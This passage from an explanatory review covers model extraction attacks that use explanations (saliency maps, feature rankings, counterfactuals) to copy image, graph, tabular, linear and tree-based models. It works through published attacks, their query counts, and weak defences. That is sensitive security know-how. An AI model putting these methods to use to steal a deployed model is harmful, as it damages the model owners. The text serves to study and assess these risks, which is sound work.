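They had chosen the very high noise level that gave the clearest maps. On MNIST, the noise's standard deviation was 1,000 times that of the images, enough to hide the digit completely. On CIFAR-10, where no noise level gave the deep networks a sharp map, the two standard deviations were equal. SmoothGrad's inventors suggest a standard deviation between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values. Less noise keeps the map closer to the raw gradient, so a setting in that range should give even less protection against this attack.

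MEGEX fared much worse with SmoothGrad, at least on CIFAR-10. Miura and colleagues set the noise to a tenth of the pixel range. The copy reached about 40% accuracy when each map averaged one or ten gradients, and about 60% when each averaged 25. Since DFME reached 81.13% without any explanation, an outsider using MEGEX would do better to ignore these maps.

The two results are compatible because the attacks use the map differently. MEGEX treats it as the gradient at one exact image and uses it to update the generator, so an error in the map misdirects the next queries. The joint loss uses the map only as an additional training target for images the outsider already has, and the scores at those images are correct. The failure of MEGEX therefore does not show that SmoothGrad protects a model.

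Averaging more gradients does not protect the model either. It makes the map easier to read, up to about 50 samples according to SmoothGrad's inventors, but it also removes random error that would have hindered the outsider. The difficulty of the task also matters. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the target was a much smaller network, LeNet-5, and MEGEX worked about as well with SmoothGrad as with raw gradients. DFME did about as well too, so the maps added little.

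### Integrated gradients

With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's value by its average slope along the path from the baseline to the image. Miura and colleagues tried to undo the averaging by requesting maps for an image x and a slightly brighter version, (1 + α)x, then subtracting one map from the other and dividing by α. The copy reached only about 40% on CIFAR-10, and the method also did badly on Fashion-MNIST.

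This is weaker evidence of protection than it looks, because the formula has two faults. Even with a perfectly computed average, it gives the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, and the published version leaves out the division that would remove them. The second fault arises because software computes the average from a limited number of steps, 50 in this case. A function of one pixel is enough to show the effect:

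f(x) = max(x − 1, 0), at x = 4, where the gradient is 1

Of 50 equal steps from 0 to 4, 38 land above 1, where the slope is 1, and the other 12 land where it is 0. The map is therefore 4 · 38/50 = 3.04. With the paper's α of 10⁻⁸, brightening the pixel moves none of the steps past 1, so the map only grows by the factor 1 + α. The formula then returns 3.04, the map the outsider started with.

Brightening the pixel by 10% and dividing by its value gives 0.98, close to the true gradient. But in a deep network the slope may change many times over that distance, and the division is impossible when the pixel is black. Miura and colleagues report that in earlier tests they could recover gradients from networks of up to four layers but struggled with ones as deep as ResNet-18, whose linear cells are too small. Integrated gradients may well hinder this kind of attack on deep networks, but the 40%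 does not establish that. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the later version of MEGEX found integrated gradients useful on Fashion-MNIST after all.

### Explanations as a second thing to learn

An outsider can train a copy to match the original model's saliency maps, in the same way that it learns to match the scores, without having to recover the gradient from a processed map. Yan and co-authors developed three attacks of this kind on image classifiers, and Oksuz and colleagues compare their results.

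The first, DTMEA, trains one copy on two tasks, predicting the target's output and predicting its explanation. The experimenter can remove the explanations without changing the rest of the design, which makes their effect unusually easy to isolate. Across four explanation methods, adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100.

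This result is compatible with the finding that gradients help most with simple models, because the two experiments measure different things. On an easy task, an outsider with enough scores already has a copy close to the best possible accuracy, so explanations can improve it only slightly. They can still help the outsider reach the same accuracy with far fewer requests. An auditor who looks only at final accuracy on an easy task could miss most of what the explanations leak.

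*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* describes the second attack, DMEAE, which needs no real images. It trains a generator with an additional loss on the explanations, which came from Grad-CAM or LIME. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the network's last internal feature maps to highlight whole regions of the image, so its maps are much coarser than a raw gradient. DMEAE nevertheless produced more accurate copies than DFME on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Simple perturbation of the explanations, a possible defence, changed the copies' accuracy by at most 0.65 points.

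XaMEA, the third, combines the map and the prediction. It also has a version for services that return no explanations, in which the outsider derives the maps from the target's predictions. Oksuz and colleagues report that this version keeps part of the advantage. The owner cannot prevent that part by withholding the maps, so only the rest is leakage caused by returning them.

### Larger images

Oksuz and colleagues, who searched for papers up to August 2026, list five attacks that use explanations to copy image classifiers. All the datasets they name for these attacks have images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, so any estimate of how much a map would help someone copy a classifier of full-size medical scans is an extrapolation. The trend from one-layer networks to ResNets suggests a modest benefit, but the gradient is also harder to obtain without a map when the image is larger.

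An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 entries, so an outsider who estimates the gradient from scores by nudging one entry at a time needs about that many requests per image. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* reduces the number by dividing the image into regions of neighbouring pixels and nudging each region as a whole. With 100 regions, a coarse gradient takes 101 scores. Approximate gradients are common in this field, and *VidModEx*, a workshop paper from 2025, describes them as the focus of earlier attacks that had access to probabilities. For full-size images, an attack that uses saliency maps should therefore be compared with one that estimates a coarse version of the map from about a hundred requests per image.

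### Graph networks, where the ranking is enough

Explanations also help outsiders copy models that take inputs other than images. A graph neural network takes a set of connected nodes as input, such as the atoms of a molecule, and its explanation is typically an importance score for each node. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes EGSteal, an attack on these networks. The outsider has some graphs from the same field, knows neither the target's architecture nor its explanation method, and receives a prediction and the importance scores for each graph they submit.

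The copy computes its own importance scores with a method called Graph-CAM. Matching these to the target's scores directly would work badly, because different models and methods use different scales. EGSteal therefore compares only the order. For each pair of nodes, it takes the difference Δ between the copy's two scores, counting the node that the target ranks higher first, and adds

−ln σ(Δ)

to the loss, where σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose the target ranks a nitrogen atom above a carbon atom, but the copy gives them 0.2 and 0.9. Then Δ is −0.7 and the loss is about 1.10. If the copy swapped the two scores, the loss would fall to about 0.40.

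The outsider can also use the ranking to get many training examples from one request. Removing a node that hardly matters to the prediction should leave the prediction unchanged, so the outsider can delete low-ranked nodes at random, or rewire their connections, and reuse the label the target gave to the original molecule. Some of these labels will be wrong if the explanation was unfaithful.

Oksuz and colleagues report that EGSteal achieved 11.59 percentage points higher fidelity than extraction from predictions alone on NCI109, a collection of molecules, with Graph-CAM explanations. The gain varied with the architecture and the explanation method. EGSteal ignores the size of the target's importance scores, so rounding them or returning only a ranked list of atoms would still give the attack nearly all the information it uses.

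A ranking of features can also give the outsider almost no help. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on models for tabular data in which the outsider used such a ranking to choose which feature to change in the next query. Across six datasets and five types of model, the ranking gave no systematic advantage over changing features at random. The paper points out that a gradient gives a direction to move in, whereas the rankings in these attacks only show which features matter. The outsider also trained the copy on predictions alone, without requiring it to reproduce the ranking as EGSteal does.

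## Training a copy on counterfactuals

An outsider learns from a ranking of features what to change in the next query, but not how far. A counterfactual gives both, because it is a complete input that received the other decision. For the applicant at (1, 1, 0), the closest input in straight-line distance that the loan model approves is (1.2, 0.7, 0.6). It scores exactly zero, so the outsider now knows one point on the decision boundary.

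Counterfactuals also balance the classes in the copy's training data. In Adult, a common test dataset of US census records, about 24% of people earn more than $50,000 a year. An outsider who submits 100 of these records gets few examples of high earners. If every response includes a counterfactual, the outsider has 100 examples of each class. But balance alone helps little, since the outsider could instead give the rarer class more weight in training.

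### One counterfactual or several

The objective given earlier, L(f(c), y) + |c − x|, produces a single counterfactual. DiCE can choose k of them together, by minimising

(1/k) · Σ L(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) · Σ |cᵢ − x| − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The first two terms average the earlier penalties over the k counterfactuals. The third rewards variety, because without it all k could be the same point. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂ to weight proximity and diversity.

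### Copies from 1,000 requests or fewer

Aïvodji and colleagues trained small neural networks as targets on three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and Default Credit. The COMPAS model predicts which offenders in Florida will reoffend within two years, and the Default Credit model predicts which credit card users in Taiwan will default. The outsider submitted between 100 and 1,000 records, received a label and one counterfactual for each, and trained a neural network on the records and counterfactuals as ordinary labelled examples.

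With 1,000 requests, fidelity reached 94–95% on Adult, 92–94% on COMPAS and about 98% on Default Credit. The copies' accuracy on Adult was within about one percentage point of the target's 84.7%.

These outsiders had real records from the same source as the target's training data. For the Adult dataset, the researchers also tested two less informed outsiders. One knew how each feature was distributed but not which values occur together, and so might submit a record of a teenager with a doctorate. The other drew every feature uniformly from its range.

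| What the outsider submits | 100 requests | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 89% | 92% | 92–94% | 94–95% |
| Features drawn separately from their true distributions | 86% | 89–90% | 92% | 93–94% |
| Features drawn uniformly | 82% | 83–84% | 84–86% | 84–86% |

The ranges cover four variants of the test, depending on whether the outsider knew the target's architecture and whether the counterfactual algorithm used the training data. Neither made a consistent difference. An outsider who didn't know the architecture tried five architectures and kept the one with the highest fidelity, which may be why not knowing it did no harm. In the last row, two of the four variants have the same fidelity and accuracy at 1,000 requests as at 500, to two decimal places. That looks more like a copying error than a plateau, so the final figure is less certain than the others.

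Fidelity rose further when each response contained three, five or seven counterfactuals. Part of the gain comes from having more data, because five counterfactuals per response triple the number of labelled inputs. In another test, Aïvodji and colleagues fixed the number at five and varied the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and larger weights tended to produce better copies. Presumably, counterfactuals close to the applicant also lie close to the boundary, and varied ones reveal different parts of it. So the qualities that make a set of counterfactuals useful to an applicant also help someone build a copy.

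### Whether the baseline was fair

For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on 8,059 Adult records and their predictions, without counterfactuals. It reached a fidelity of 81.28%, slightly below the copies made from 100 uniformly random inputs and their counterfactuals. But this copy had probably learned to give everyone the same label, which would make it an unfair baseline for judging how much the counterfactuals help.

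The baseline copy's accuracy was 76.06% on Adult and 77.86% on Default Credit. According to the class counts in Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, 75.9% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and 77.9% of the credit card users did not default. A copy that always predicts the more common class would have almost exactly these accuracies. Its fidelity would be the share of test records that the target puts in that class, and 81.28% is a plausible share for a target with 84.7% accuracy. On both datasets, the paper also reports identical figures for the baseline with known and unknown architectures, which would be a strange coincidence if the copies had learned anything.

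It isn't clear why the training failed. The target learned from equally unbalanced data without this problem, so imbalance can't be the whole reason.

A copy that labels everyone in Adult a low earner already has a fidelity of 81%. Compared with that baseline, the 94–95% in the table means about 70% less disagreement, while the 84–86% from uniform inputs means only 13–24% less.

COMPAS gives a better comparison, because its classes are nearly equal in size. There, copies trained on the same 1,192 predictions reached a fidelity of 71% with the target's own architecture and 85% with the best alternative. An outsider who also tried several architectures but received counterfactuals reached 92–93% with 1,000 requests, about eight points above the stronger baseline.

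Later studies use stronger baselines. In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) trained label-only copies on roughly balanced data about credit and house prices. In one version, they submitted the records that differed most from one another, to avoid near-duplicates. Copies trained with counterfactuals still agreed with the target more often, but the gap narrowed as requests increased. When good borrowers outnumbered bad ones by five to one in the outsider's data, the label-only copies varied more from run to run, while those trained with counterfactuals stayed stable. This supports the argument about class balance, although the outsider could also have reweighted the data.

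Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactuals to add training examples across classes and combined this with distillation, in which the copy learns to imitate the target's outputs. Their targets were gradient-boosted trees and neural networks trained on security data. Oksuz and colleagues report that these copies did better than copies trained on predictions alone or distilled without counterfactuals.

An outsider without explanations can also find the boundary by binary search, querying labels for points between a refused and an approved applicant. Ten queries shrink the gap to about a thousandth of its original length. Magara and colleagues included this search in CUTPURSE, their attack on tabular models, which does not use explanations. On models with continuous features, CUTPURSE's fidelity was 7 percentage points higher than that of a published attack that received LIME explanations. They assumed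 that the outsider sees probabilities and builds a copy of the same type as the target, and they did not test counterfactuals.

If finding a boundary point takes about ten label queries, then 1,000 requests with counterfactuals should be compared with about 10,000 label queries placed by such a search. None of the papers discussed here makes that comparison. The search also finds an arbitrary point on the boundary, whereas the closest counterfactual shows the boundary's orientation.

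### Boundary shift

Treating counterfactuals as ordinary examples introduces an error. Suppose the service returns counterfactuals slightly past the boundary, and gives the applicant at (1, 1, 0) the point (1.22, 0.67, 0.66), which scores 0.49. The outsider has a refusal at −4.9 and an approval at 0.49. Training tends to place the copy's boundary about midway between examples with different labels, so the boundary passes through a point that the target scores at about −2.2. The copy then approves everyone who scores between −2.2 and 0, whom the lender refuses.

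Wang and colleagues call this "boundary shift". It is worst when the outsider has sent few requests, because the copy's boundary then depends heavily on which distant records those requests happened to include.

Their remedy, DualCF, submits the counterfactual as a new query and requests a counterfactual for it. In the example, the service would return (1.18, 0.73, 0.54), which scores −0.49. The midpoint between the two counterfactuals is (1.2, 0.7, 0.6), exactly on the boundary. DualCF trains the copy only on such pairs and keeps both members of each pair in the same training batch. A variant, DualCFX, also uses the original record.

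Wang and colleagues plotted agreement with the target, averaged over 100 runs. On all five of their datasets, two of them artificial, DualCF and DualCFX had the highest agreement when requests were few. Dissanayake and Dutta later ran DualCFX against the original method on Default Credit and on HELOC, a dataset about home equity loans. Their results on held-out records were:

| Dataset | Copy's architecture | Original method, 100 starting records | Original method, 200 starting records | DualCFX, 100 starting records |
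|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default Credit | Same as target | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Default Credit | Different | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| HELOC | Same as target | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| HELOC | Different | 92% | 95% | 91% |

With 100 starting records each, DualCFX is ahead of the original method by three to six points in three cases and behind by one in the fourth. But DualCFX requests two counterfactuals for each starting record, so the fair comparison is with the original method using 200 records. In that comparison, DualCFX is ahead by only one to three points in three cases and behind by four in the other. Boundary shift is a problem for the outsider, but sending more records solves much of it.

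A service might try to hide the boundary by returning only counterfactuals that the model approves with high probability. Wang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 and found little difference in the copies. They explain that networks become overconfident during training, so the probability rises past 0.9 close to the boundary. A threshold would not stop DualCF on the loan model either. At 0.9, the pair moves to scores of 2.2 and −2.2, but the midpoint stays on the boundary. The distance measure used to choose counterfactuals mattered more. When requests were few, straight-line distance produced better copies on the real datasets than measures that favour changing only a few features.

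DualCF works only if the service explains favourable decisions, because the counterfactuals it submits are approved applicants. Wang and colleagues suggest explaining decisions in only one direction as a countermeasure. This gives less protection than it seems to, because the outsider can find the missing refusal with label queries. In the loan example, the midpoint between (1, 1, 0) and its counterfactual scores −2.2, and the next two midpoints towards the counterfactual score −0.86 and −0.18. The lender refuses all three, so after three label queries the outsider has a refusal closer to the boundary than the one DualCF would have obtained.

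### Services that explain only refusals

Dissanayake and Dutta consider this restricted service the more common case, since approved applicants rarely need to know what would get them refused. The restriction makes boundary shift worse for the original method. Every counterfactual now lies just inside the approved region, while many of the refusals lie far from the boundary, so the copy's boundary tends to shift toward the refusals and the copy approves too many people. The classes also become unbalanced: if the lender refuses 200 of 400 applicants, the outsider ends up with 200 refusals and 400 approvals, 200 of which are counterfactuals.

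Their solution, Counterfactual Clamping, leaves the queries alone and changes the training loss. The outsider knows that the target gives a counterfactual a probability of 0.5 or slightly more. If the copy gives it a probability p, the loss in the usual version is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p) − ln 2 if p is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise

With clamping, a counterfactual adds about 0.087 to the loss if the copy gives it an approval probability p of 0.3, and nothing if p is 0.5 or 0.8. The ordinary loss for an approved example is −ln p, which is 0.69 at 0.5 and still 0.22 at 0.8, so ordinary training keeps raising the counterfactual's probability and pushes the copy's boundary away from it. Clamping prevents this once the counterfactual is on the approved side. The ordinary loss still applies to the submitted records.

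Dissanayake and Dutta also tried a simpler version, which gives counterfactuals the label 0.5 and penalises any departure from it. It did worse because some counterfactuals lie well inside the approved region, and forcing the copy to treat them as boundary points pulls its boundary too far into that region.

They compared clamping with ordinary training on 400 submitted records, with the same architecture for copy and target, and averaged fidelity over 100 runs:

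| Dataset | Real records, ordinary training | Real records, clamping | Uniform inputs, ordinary training | Uniform inputs, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Default Credit | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

The classes in Adult and Default Credit were made equal in size by dropping records from the larger one, so a copy that gives everyone the same label would have a fidelity of around 50% on real records. The figures for ordinary training are therefore better evidence than the original experiment that counterfactual attacks work. But the copies in both columns were trained on counterfactuals, so the difference between the columns measures the gain from a better loss, not the extra leakage from counterfactuals.

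The outsider's copy is still less faithful when only refusals are explained. With 200 starting records and the target's architecture, clamping on refusals alone reached a fidelity of 98% on Default Credit and 92% on HELOC, while DualCFX, which uses explanations of both decisions, reached 99% and 98%. When clamping received the same data as DualCFX, it did at least as well in every comparison. Differences of two or three points mean little here, because the paper reports clamping's fidelity as 92% in one table and 95% in another for HELOC with 200 records and apparently the same architectures.

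The kind of counterfactual usually made little difference to fidelity. On HELOC with 200 records, clamping reached 96% fidelity with the closest counterfactuals, 96% with ones chosen to change few features, and 95% when DiCE had to leave four features unchanged. Returning the nearest real record that the model accepts also gave 96%. Fidelity was only 82% with C-CHVAE, which uses a second network to keep counterfactuals realistic and often places them further inside the approved region.

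### How quickly the error can fall

Dissanayake and Dutta also prove how the error shrinks for an outsider who uses the direction of each counterfactual as well as its position. If a ball centered on a refused applicant grows until it touches the decision boundary, the point of contact is the closest counterfactual. The boundary there is perpendicular to the line back to the applicant, so the outsider can calculate the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the boundary at that point.

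Now suppose that the approved region is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It then lies entirely on one side of every tangent plane, and n planes enclose it in a flat-sided shape called a polytope. A copy that approves everyone inside the polytope never refuses anyone whom the target approves. Its only errors are in the gaps between the flat sides and the curved boundary. For d features, the expected fidelity is 1 − ε, where ε shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

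n^(−2/(d − 1))

With three features, doubling the number of counterfactuals halves this bound. Halving it takes about 23 times as many counterfactuals with ten features, as in the version of HELOC they used, and about 2,000 times as many with 23 features.

The theorem holds as n becomes large. It requires a convex approved region with a smooth boundary, counterfactuals that are exactly the closest by straight-line distance, independent random queries, and fidelity measured over uniformly distributed inputs. Few neural networks have a convex approved region. If the refused region is convex instead, the tangent planes still exist, but the outsider needs denser queries to spread them evenly over the boundary. In the experiments on Adult and HELOC, the error fell faster than the formula predicts, so a lender whose model uses many features should not rely on the formula for protection.

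For ReLU networks, a second theorem drops the convexity assumption. It divides the input space into small cubes and assumes that the boundary is flat within each cube it crosses, so one closest counterfactual per cube is enough to reconstruct it. Let k be the number of cubes that the boundary crosses. For each of them, some share of all possible inputs have their counterfactual in that cube, and v is the smallest of these shares. After n uniformly random queries, the outsider has a counterfactual in every cube with a probability of at least

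1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

If the boundary crosses 100 cubes (k = 100) and v is 0.001, about 7,600 queries give a 95% chance of success, or about 760 if v is 0.01. Explaining only refusals lowers v, because approved applicants no longer produce counterfactuals. An outsider can't calculate k and v for a secret model, but the owner could estimate them by generating counterfactuals for random inputs and recording where they fall.

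Clamping relies on a weaker result, which does not need the closest counterfactuals. If the copy and the target give the same probability at every counterfactual, and neither model's output changes too quickly, then their probabilities must also be close at nearby points. The bound on the difference is proportional to how fast the two outputs can change. This suggests that targets whose output can change faster are harder to copy, and in the experiments their copies did have lower fidelity.

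Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) point out in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* that none of these trained copies is guaranteed to be functionally equivalent to its target. But a linear model's boundary is flat everywhere, so a single closest counterfactual can reveal all of it. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that this works if the distance measure is differentiable, as straight-line distance is.

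## Recovering linear models and decision trees exactly from counterfactuals

A single counterfactual can reveal the loan model's whole approval rule. For the applicant at (1, 1, 0), the closest one in straight-line distance was (1.2, 0.7, 0.6). The change of (0.2, −0.3, 0.6) is perpendicular to the boundary, and so are the weights of a linear model. The change is therefore proportional to the weights, and the outsider can use it in their place. At the counterfactual, the weighted sum is 0.2 · 1.2 − 0.3 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.39. The copy is

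approve if 0.2 · income − 0.3 · debt + 0.6 · savings ≥ 0.39

Multiplying everything by ten gives the lender's own formula. The outsider doesn't know the factor is ten, but the factor doesn't affect any decision.

The factor does affect the probabilities. A lender with weights and a constant twice as large would return the same counterfactual but give this applicant an approval probability of about 0.00006 instead of 0.007. If the service also returns the probability, the outsider can convert it into the score of −4.9. The copy's score is 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.39 = −0.49, so the factor is ten.

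With labels alone, the outsider would have to find three points on the loan model's boundary by binary search. At about ten requests per search, that takes about 30 requests and yields an approximate copy. The extra information leaked by a counterfactual reduces this to one request.

### How the distance measure changes the leak

The result depends on how the service defines "closest". If it minimises the sum of the absolute changes instead, the smallest change is to raise savings alone by 4.9 / 6, because a unit of savings raises the score by 6, more than a unit of any other feature. The service then returns about (1, 1, 0.82). A third option is to minimise the largest single change, which moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction raises the score.

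| What the service minimises | Counterfactual for (1, 1, 0) | What it reveals besides one boundary point |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | (1.2, 0.7, 0.6) | The ratio of all the weights |
| Sum of absolute changes | (1, 1, 0.82) | Savings has the largest weight, and it is positive |
| Largest single change | (1.45, 0.55, 0.45) | The sign of every weight |

The counterfactual in the second row leaves most decisions uncertain. It tells the outsider that the weights of income and debt are no larger in magnitude than that of savings, but not their exact values or signs. A decision is certain only if the applicant's savings differ from 0.82 by at least the sum of the amounts by which income and debt each differ from 1. If all three features run from 0 to 1 and applicants are spread evenly, this holds for about 9% of cases, whereas the counterfactual in the first row determines the decision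 in all of them.

Otto and colleagues prove the general result for linear models, including logistic regression. They assume that every feature can take any real value, that at least one weight is not zero, and that the service returns an exact closest counterfactual. The distance measure must be a norm, as all three in the table are. If the norm is differentiable everywhere except at zero, one counterfactual reveals the boundary, as long as the submitted input is not already on it. The weights are proportional to the gradient of the norm at the change c − x. Of the three measures, only straight-line distance meets the differentiability condition.

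This is because the ball around the applicant grows until it touches the boundary, and only one flat surface can touch a ball at a given point. With the sum of absolute changes, the growing shape is an octahedron, and with the largest single change it is a cube. Both usually touch the boundary at a corner, where many surfaces with different tilts would fit.

For such norms, Otto and colleagues show that d + 1 counterfactuals are enough to recover a model with d features, unless the first input lies on the boundary. Their method works because a linear model's counterfactuals can point in the same direction for every applicant. After one response, the outsider knows this direction and can choose further inputs that are certain to give independent boundary points.

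The loan model needs only three requests. When the service minimises the sum of absolute changes, it raises savings to 0.817 for (1, 1, 0), 0.317 for (1, 0, 0) and 0.65 for (0, 0, 0). Removing the debt lowers the required savings by a half, and adding income lowers them by a third. The approval rule is therefore

savings ≥ 0.65 − income / 3 + debt / 2

which is the lender's formula divided by six. The first response can always serve as one of the boundary points in this way, so d requests suffice.

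This adds little to a service that already returns probabilities. As we saw earlier, four probabilities reveal the entire loan model. A counterfactual based on the sum of absolute changes saves one of those four requests, because it reveals the weight of savings and later counterfactuals add nothing that the score doesn't already imply. A straight-line counterfactual saves three. With 50 features, an outsider needs 51 requests with probabilities alone, 50 with the first kind of counterfactual added, and one with the second.

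For a linear model, the less revealing measure also gives simpler advice, since "save more" is easier to follow than changing three things at once. The DualCF experiments suggested the same for neural networks.

Keeping the distance measure secret protects the model only a little. Suppose the lender counts each change in income double when it computes straight-line distance. The change it returns is then about (0.05, −0.32, 0.64), and an outsider who assumes ordinary distance infers an income weight a quarter of its true size. But the counterfactual still lies on the boundary under any norm, so an outsider can ignore the direction and recover the rule from d boundary points, which needs at most d − 1 extra requests.

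### Robust counterfactuals and frozen features

An exact counterfactual is fragile, because an applicant who saves slightly less than it suggests will be refused again. A robust counterfactual is the closest input around which every point within a given radius also gets the desired decision. With a radius of 0.07 in straight-line distance, the loan service would return (1.22, 0.67, 0.66), which scores 0.49.

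Otto and colleagues find that an outsider who knows the radius needs one robust counterfactual and one label if the norm is differentiable, and d + 1 of each otherwise. They conclude that robustness adds protection, but in practice it adds very little, because the extra requests are for labels and a refused applicant already has the label. The change of (0.22, −0.33, 0.66) is still proportional to the weights, and moving back by 0.07 gives the boundary point.

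If the service also explains approvals, an outsider who doesn't know the radius needs only one more request, because they can find the boundary from a pair of counterfactuals, as in the DualCF example.

The theorems do not cover features that the service refuses to change, or categories such as type of employment. In the loan model, the weights are still fairly easy to recover when a feature is frozen. If the service may not alter income, the straight-line counterfactual for (1, 1, 0) is about (1, 0.67, 0.65), which shows that the weights of debt and savings are in the ratio −3 : 6. A second request with income 0 returns (0, 0.54, 0.92). In units where savings has weight 6, the debt and savings terms add up to 1.9 in the first response and 3.9 in the second, so income has weight 2. Each frozen feature adds one request. Categories are harder, because a model whose inputs can take only a few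 values may have no input exactly on its boundary.

Otto and colleagues also consider an outsider who cannot choose the queries and has only a handful of past decisions. Suppose the lender approved an applicant at (1, 0, 0.5) and refused one at (1, 0.5, 0.25). A linear model's score changes at a constant rate along a line, so it must keep falling beyond the second applicant. The outsider can therefore predict, without asking, that the lender would refuse an applicant at (1, 1, 0), the next point at the same spacing. In general, the outsider checks whether every set of weights that fits the known decisions gives the same result for a new applicant. Linear programming does this quickly, even with many decisions. Each counterfactual narrows the possible weights further, since it fixes a point on the boundary and rules out any boundary closer to the applicant.

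### Finding the splits of a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether savings are above 0.4, and returns the label at the end of the path. Each test is a split, and each endpoint is a leaf. The splits divide the input space into boxes with one label each. A forest combines the votes of many trees and divides the space into more boxes. The boundary consists of flat pieces, each perpendicular to one axis, so a straight-line counterfactual locates only one piece.

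The Tree Reconstruction Attack of Khouna and colleagues finds the pieces one at a time. It needs a service that accepts an input and a box, and returns the input's label along with a counterfactual from inside that box, or a statement that none exists. The attack starts with the whole input space as its only box and repeats four steps:

1. Take a box from the list and submit its centre.
2. If the service returns a counterfactual, note which features changed and their new values.
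3. Cut the box at those values and add the pieces to the list.
4. If the box contains no counterfactual, give the whole box the label of its centre and remove it from the list.

The attack ends when the list is empty. The copy is then functionally equivalent to the target, and the outsider knows it.

Take a lender that looks at debt and savings, both between 0 and 1, and approves an applicant only if savings are above 0.4 and debt is at most 0.7. The attack proceeds as follows, with inputs written as (debt, savings):

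| Request | Box | Centre and label | Counterfactual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | (0.5, 0.5), approved | (0.5, 0.4) | Cut at savings 0.4 |
| 2 | Savings above 0.4 | (0.5, 0.7), approved | (0.7, 0.7) | Cut at debt 0.7 |
| 3 | Savings up to 0.4 | (0.5, 0.2), refused | None | Refuse all |
| 4 | Savings above 0.4, debt up to 0.7 | (0.35, 0.7), approved | None | Approve all |
| 5 | Savings above 0.4, debt above 0.7 | (0.85, 0.7), refused | None | Refuse all |

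The outsider has the right rule after two requests, and the other three requests only confirm it. Khouna and colleagues allow for stopping early by giving each new piece a provisional label, which is the label of the centre on one side of the cut and that of the counterfactual on the other.

The counterfactual that the service returns only has to be locally closest to the submitted input, meaning that any small move bringing it closer would undo the change of decision. In the first request, (0.7, 0.5) would also have qualified and would have revealed the other split.

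The most valuable response to a counterfactual query may be "none exists", because label queries can never rule out a small box with a different label somewhere between the inputs already tried. Narrow bumps made exact recovery of neural networks impossible in the worst case for the same reason. A request for the nearest input with a different decision finds such a box at once, however small it is.

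### Competitive analysis

Some trees take more requests simply because they are larger, so a raw count is a poor measure of how good an attack is. Competitive analysis, a tool for studying algorithms that must act on incomplete information, compares the attack with that of an ideal attacker who already knows the tree. A standard example is a robot mapping an unfamiliar house. Its route is compared with the shortest route for a robot that already has the floor plan and only has to verify it.

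For the tree above, an outsider who already knew the rule could confirm it with three requests, one per box, while the attack used five. The attack can need more if it finds the splits in an unhelpful order. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with savings of up to 0.4, approves the rest if their debt is at most 0.55, and refers the others to a loan officer. The nearest different decision to (0.5, 0.5) is now at debt 0.55, so the attack splits there first. The savings boundary runs through both halves, so the attack has to find it twice. That takes seven requests, while someone who knew the rule would still need three.

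Khouna and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. If sᵢ is the number of different thresholds on feature i and n is their total, the attack never needs more than

(2 · (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1) ⋯ (s_d + 1) − 1) / (n + 1)

times as many requests as the informed outsider. With one threshold on each of two features, this is 7/3. (An earlier version of the paper divides by 2n + 1, because it counts requests for finding the splits as well as for confirming the boxes. Someone who knows the splits can skip the first kind.) They also prove that no method that works purely by cutting boxes at the counterfactuals it receives can guarantee a better ratio, wherever in the box it places its queries.

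The top line of the formula is the largest number of requests the attack can need, and it grows quickly with the number of features. With one threshold per feature, the maximum is 2,047 requests for ten features and about two million for 20. If the tree has a different label in every cell of the grid, any attacker needs at least one request per cell. But a tree with a single long branch can also force the attack to search the full grid, even though 21 requests would be enough to confirm it.

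### Results on trees and forests

Khouna and colleagues tested the attack on decision trees trained on five datasets, with depth limits from 4 to 10 and with no limit. They compared it with PathFinding, a 2016 attack that also recovers decision trees but needs the service to return an identifier for the leaf each input reaches. The new attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer requests. The gap was smaller for large trees on Adult and a student performance dataset, which have 41 and 43 features after encoding, compared with 5 to 19 for the others. This fits the bound, which grows with the number of features.

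This comparison shows that a counterfactual restricted to a box helps an attacker much more than a leaf identifier does. It doesn't measure how much more counterfactuals leak than labels alone, since each attack uses information that an ordinary label service would not return.

PathFinding cannot attack forests. There, Khouna and colleagues compared their attack with the two learning-based ones from the previous section, the original method and DualCF, on COMPAS:

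| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Requests for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

The learning-based attacks reached a fidelity of 98–100% with 3,000 requests. The researchers fixed that number in advance to give the copies time to converge, so it doesn't measure how many requests the attacks needed, though their fidelity did rise more slowly than that of exact reconstruction. For many purposes, the practical advantage of exact reconstruction is the proof that the copy is equivalent to the original, since a competitor would hardly notice a fidelity gap of at most two percentage points.

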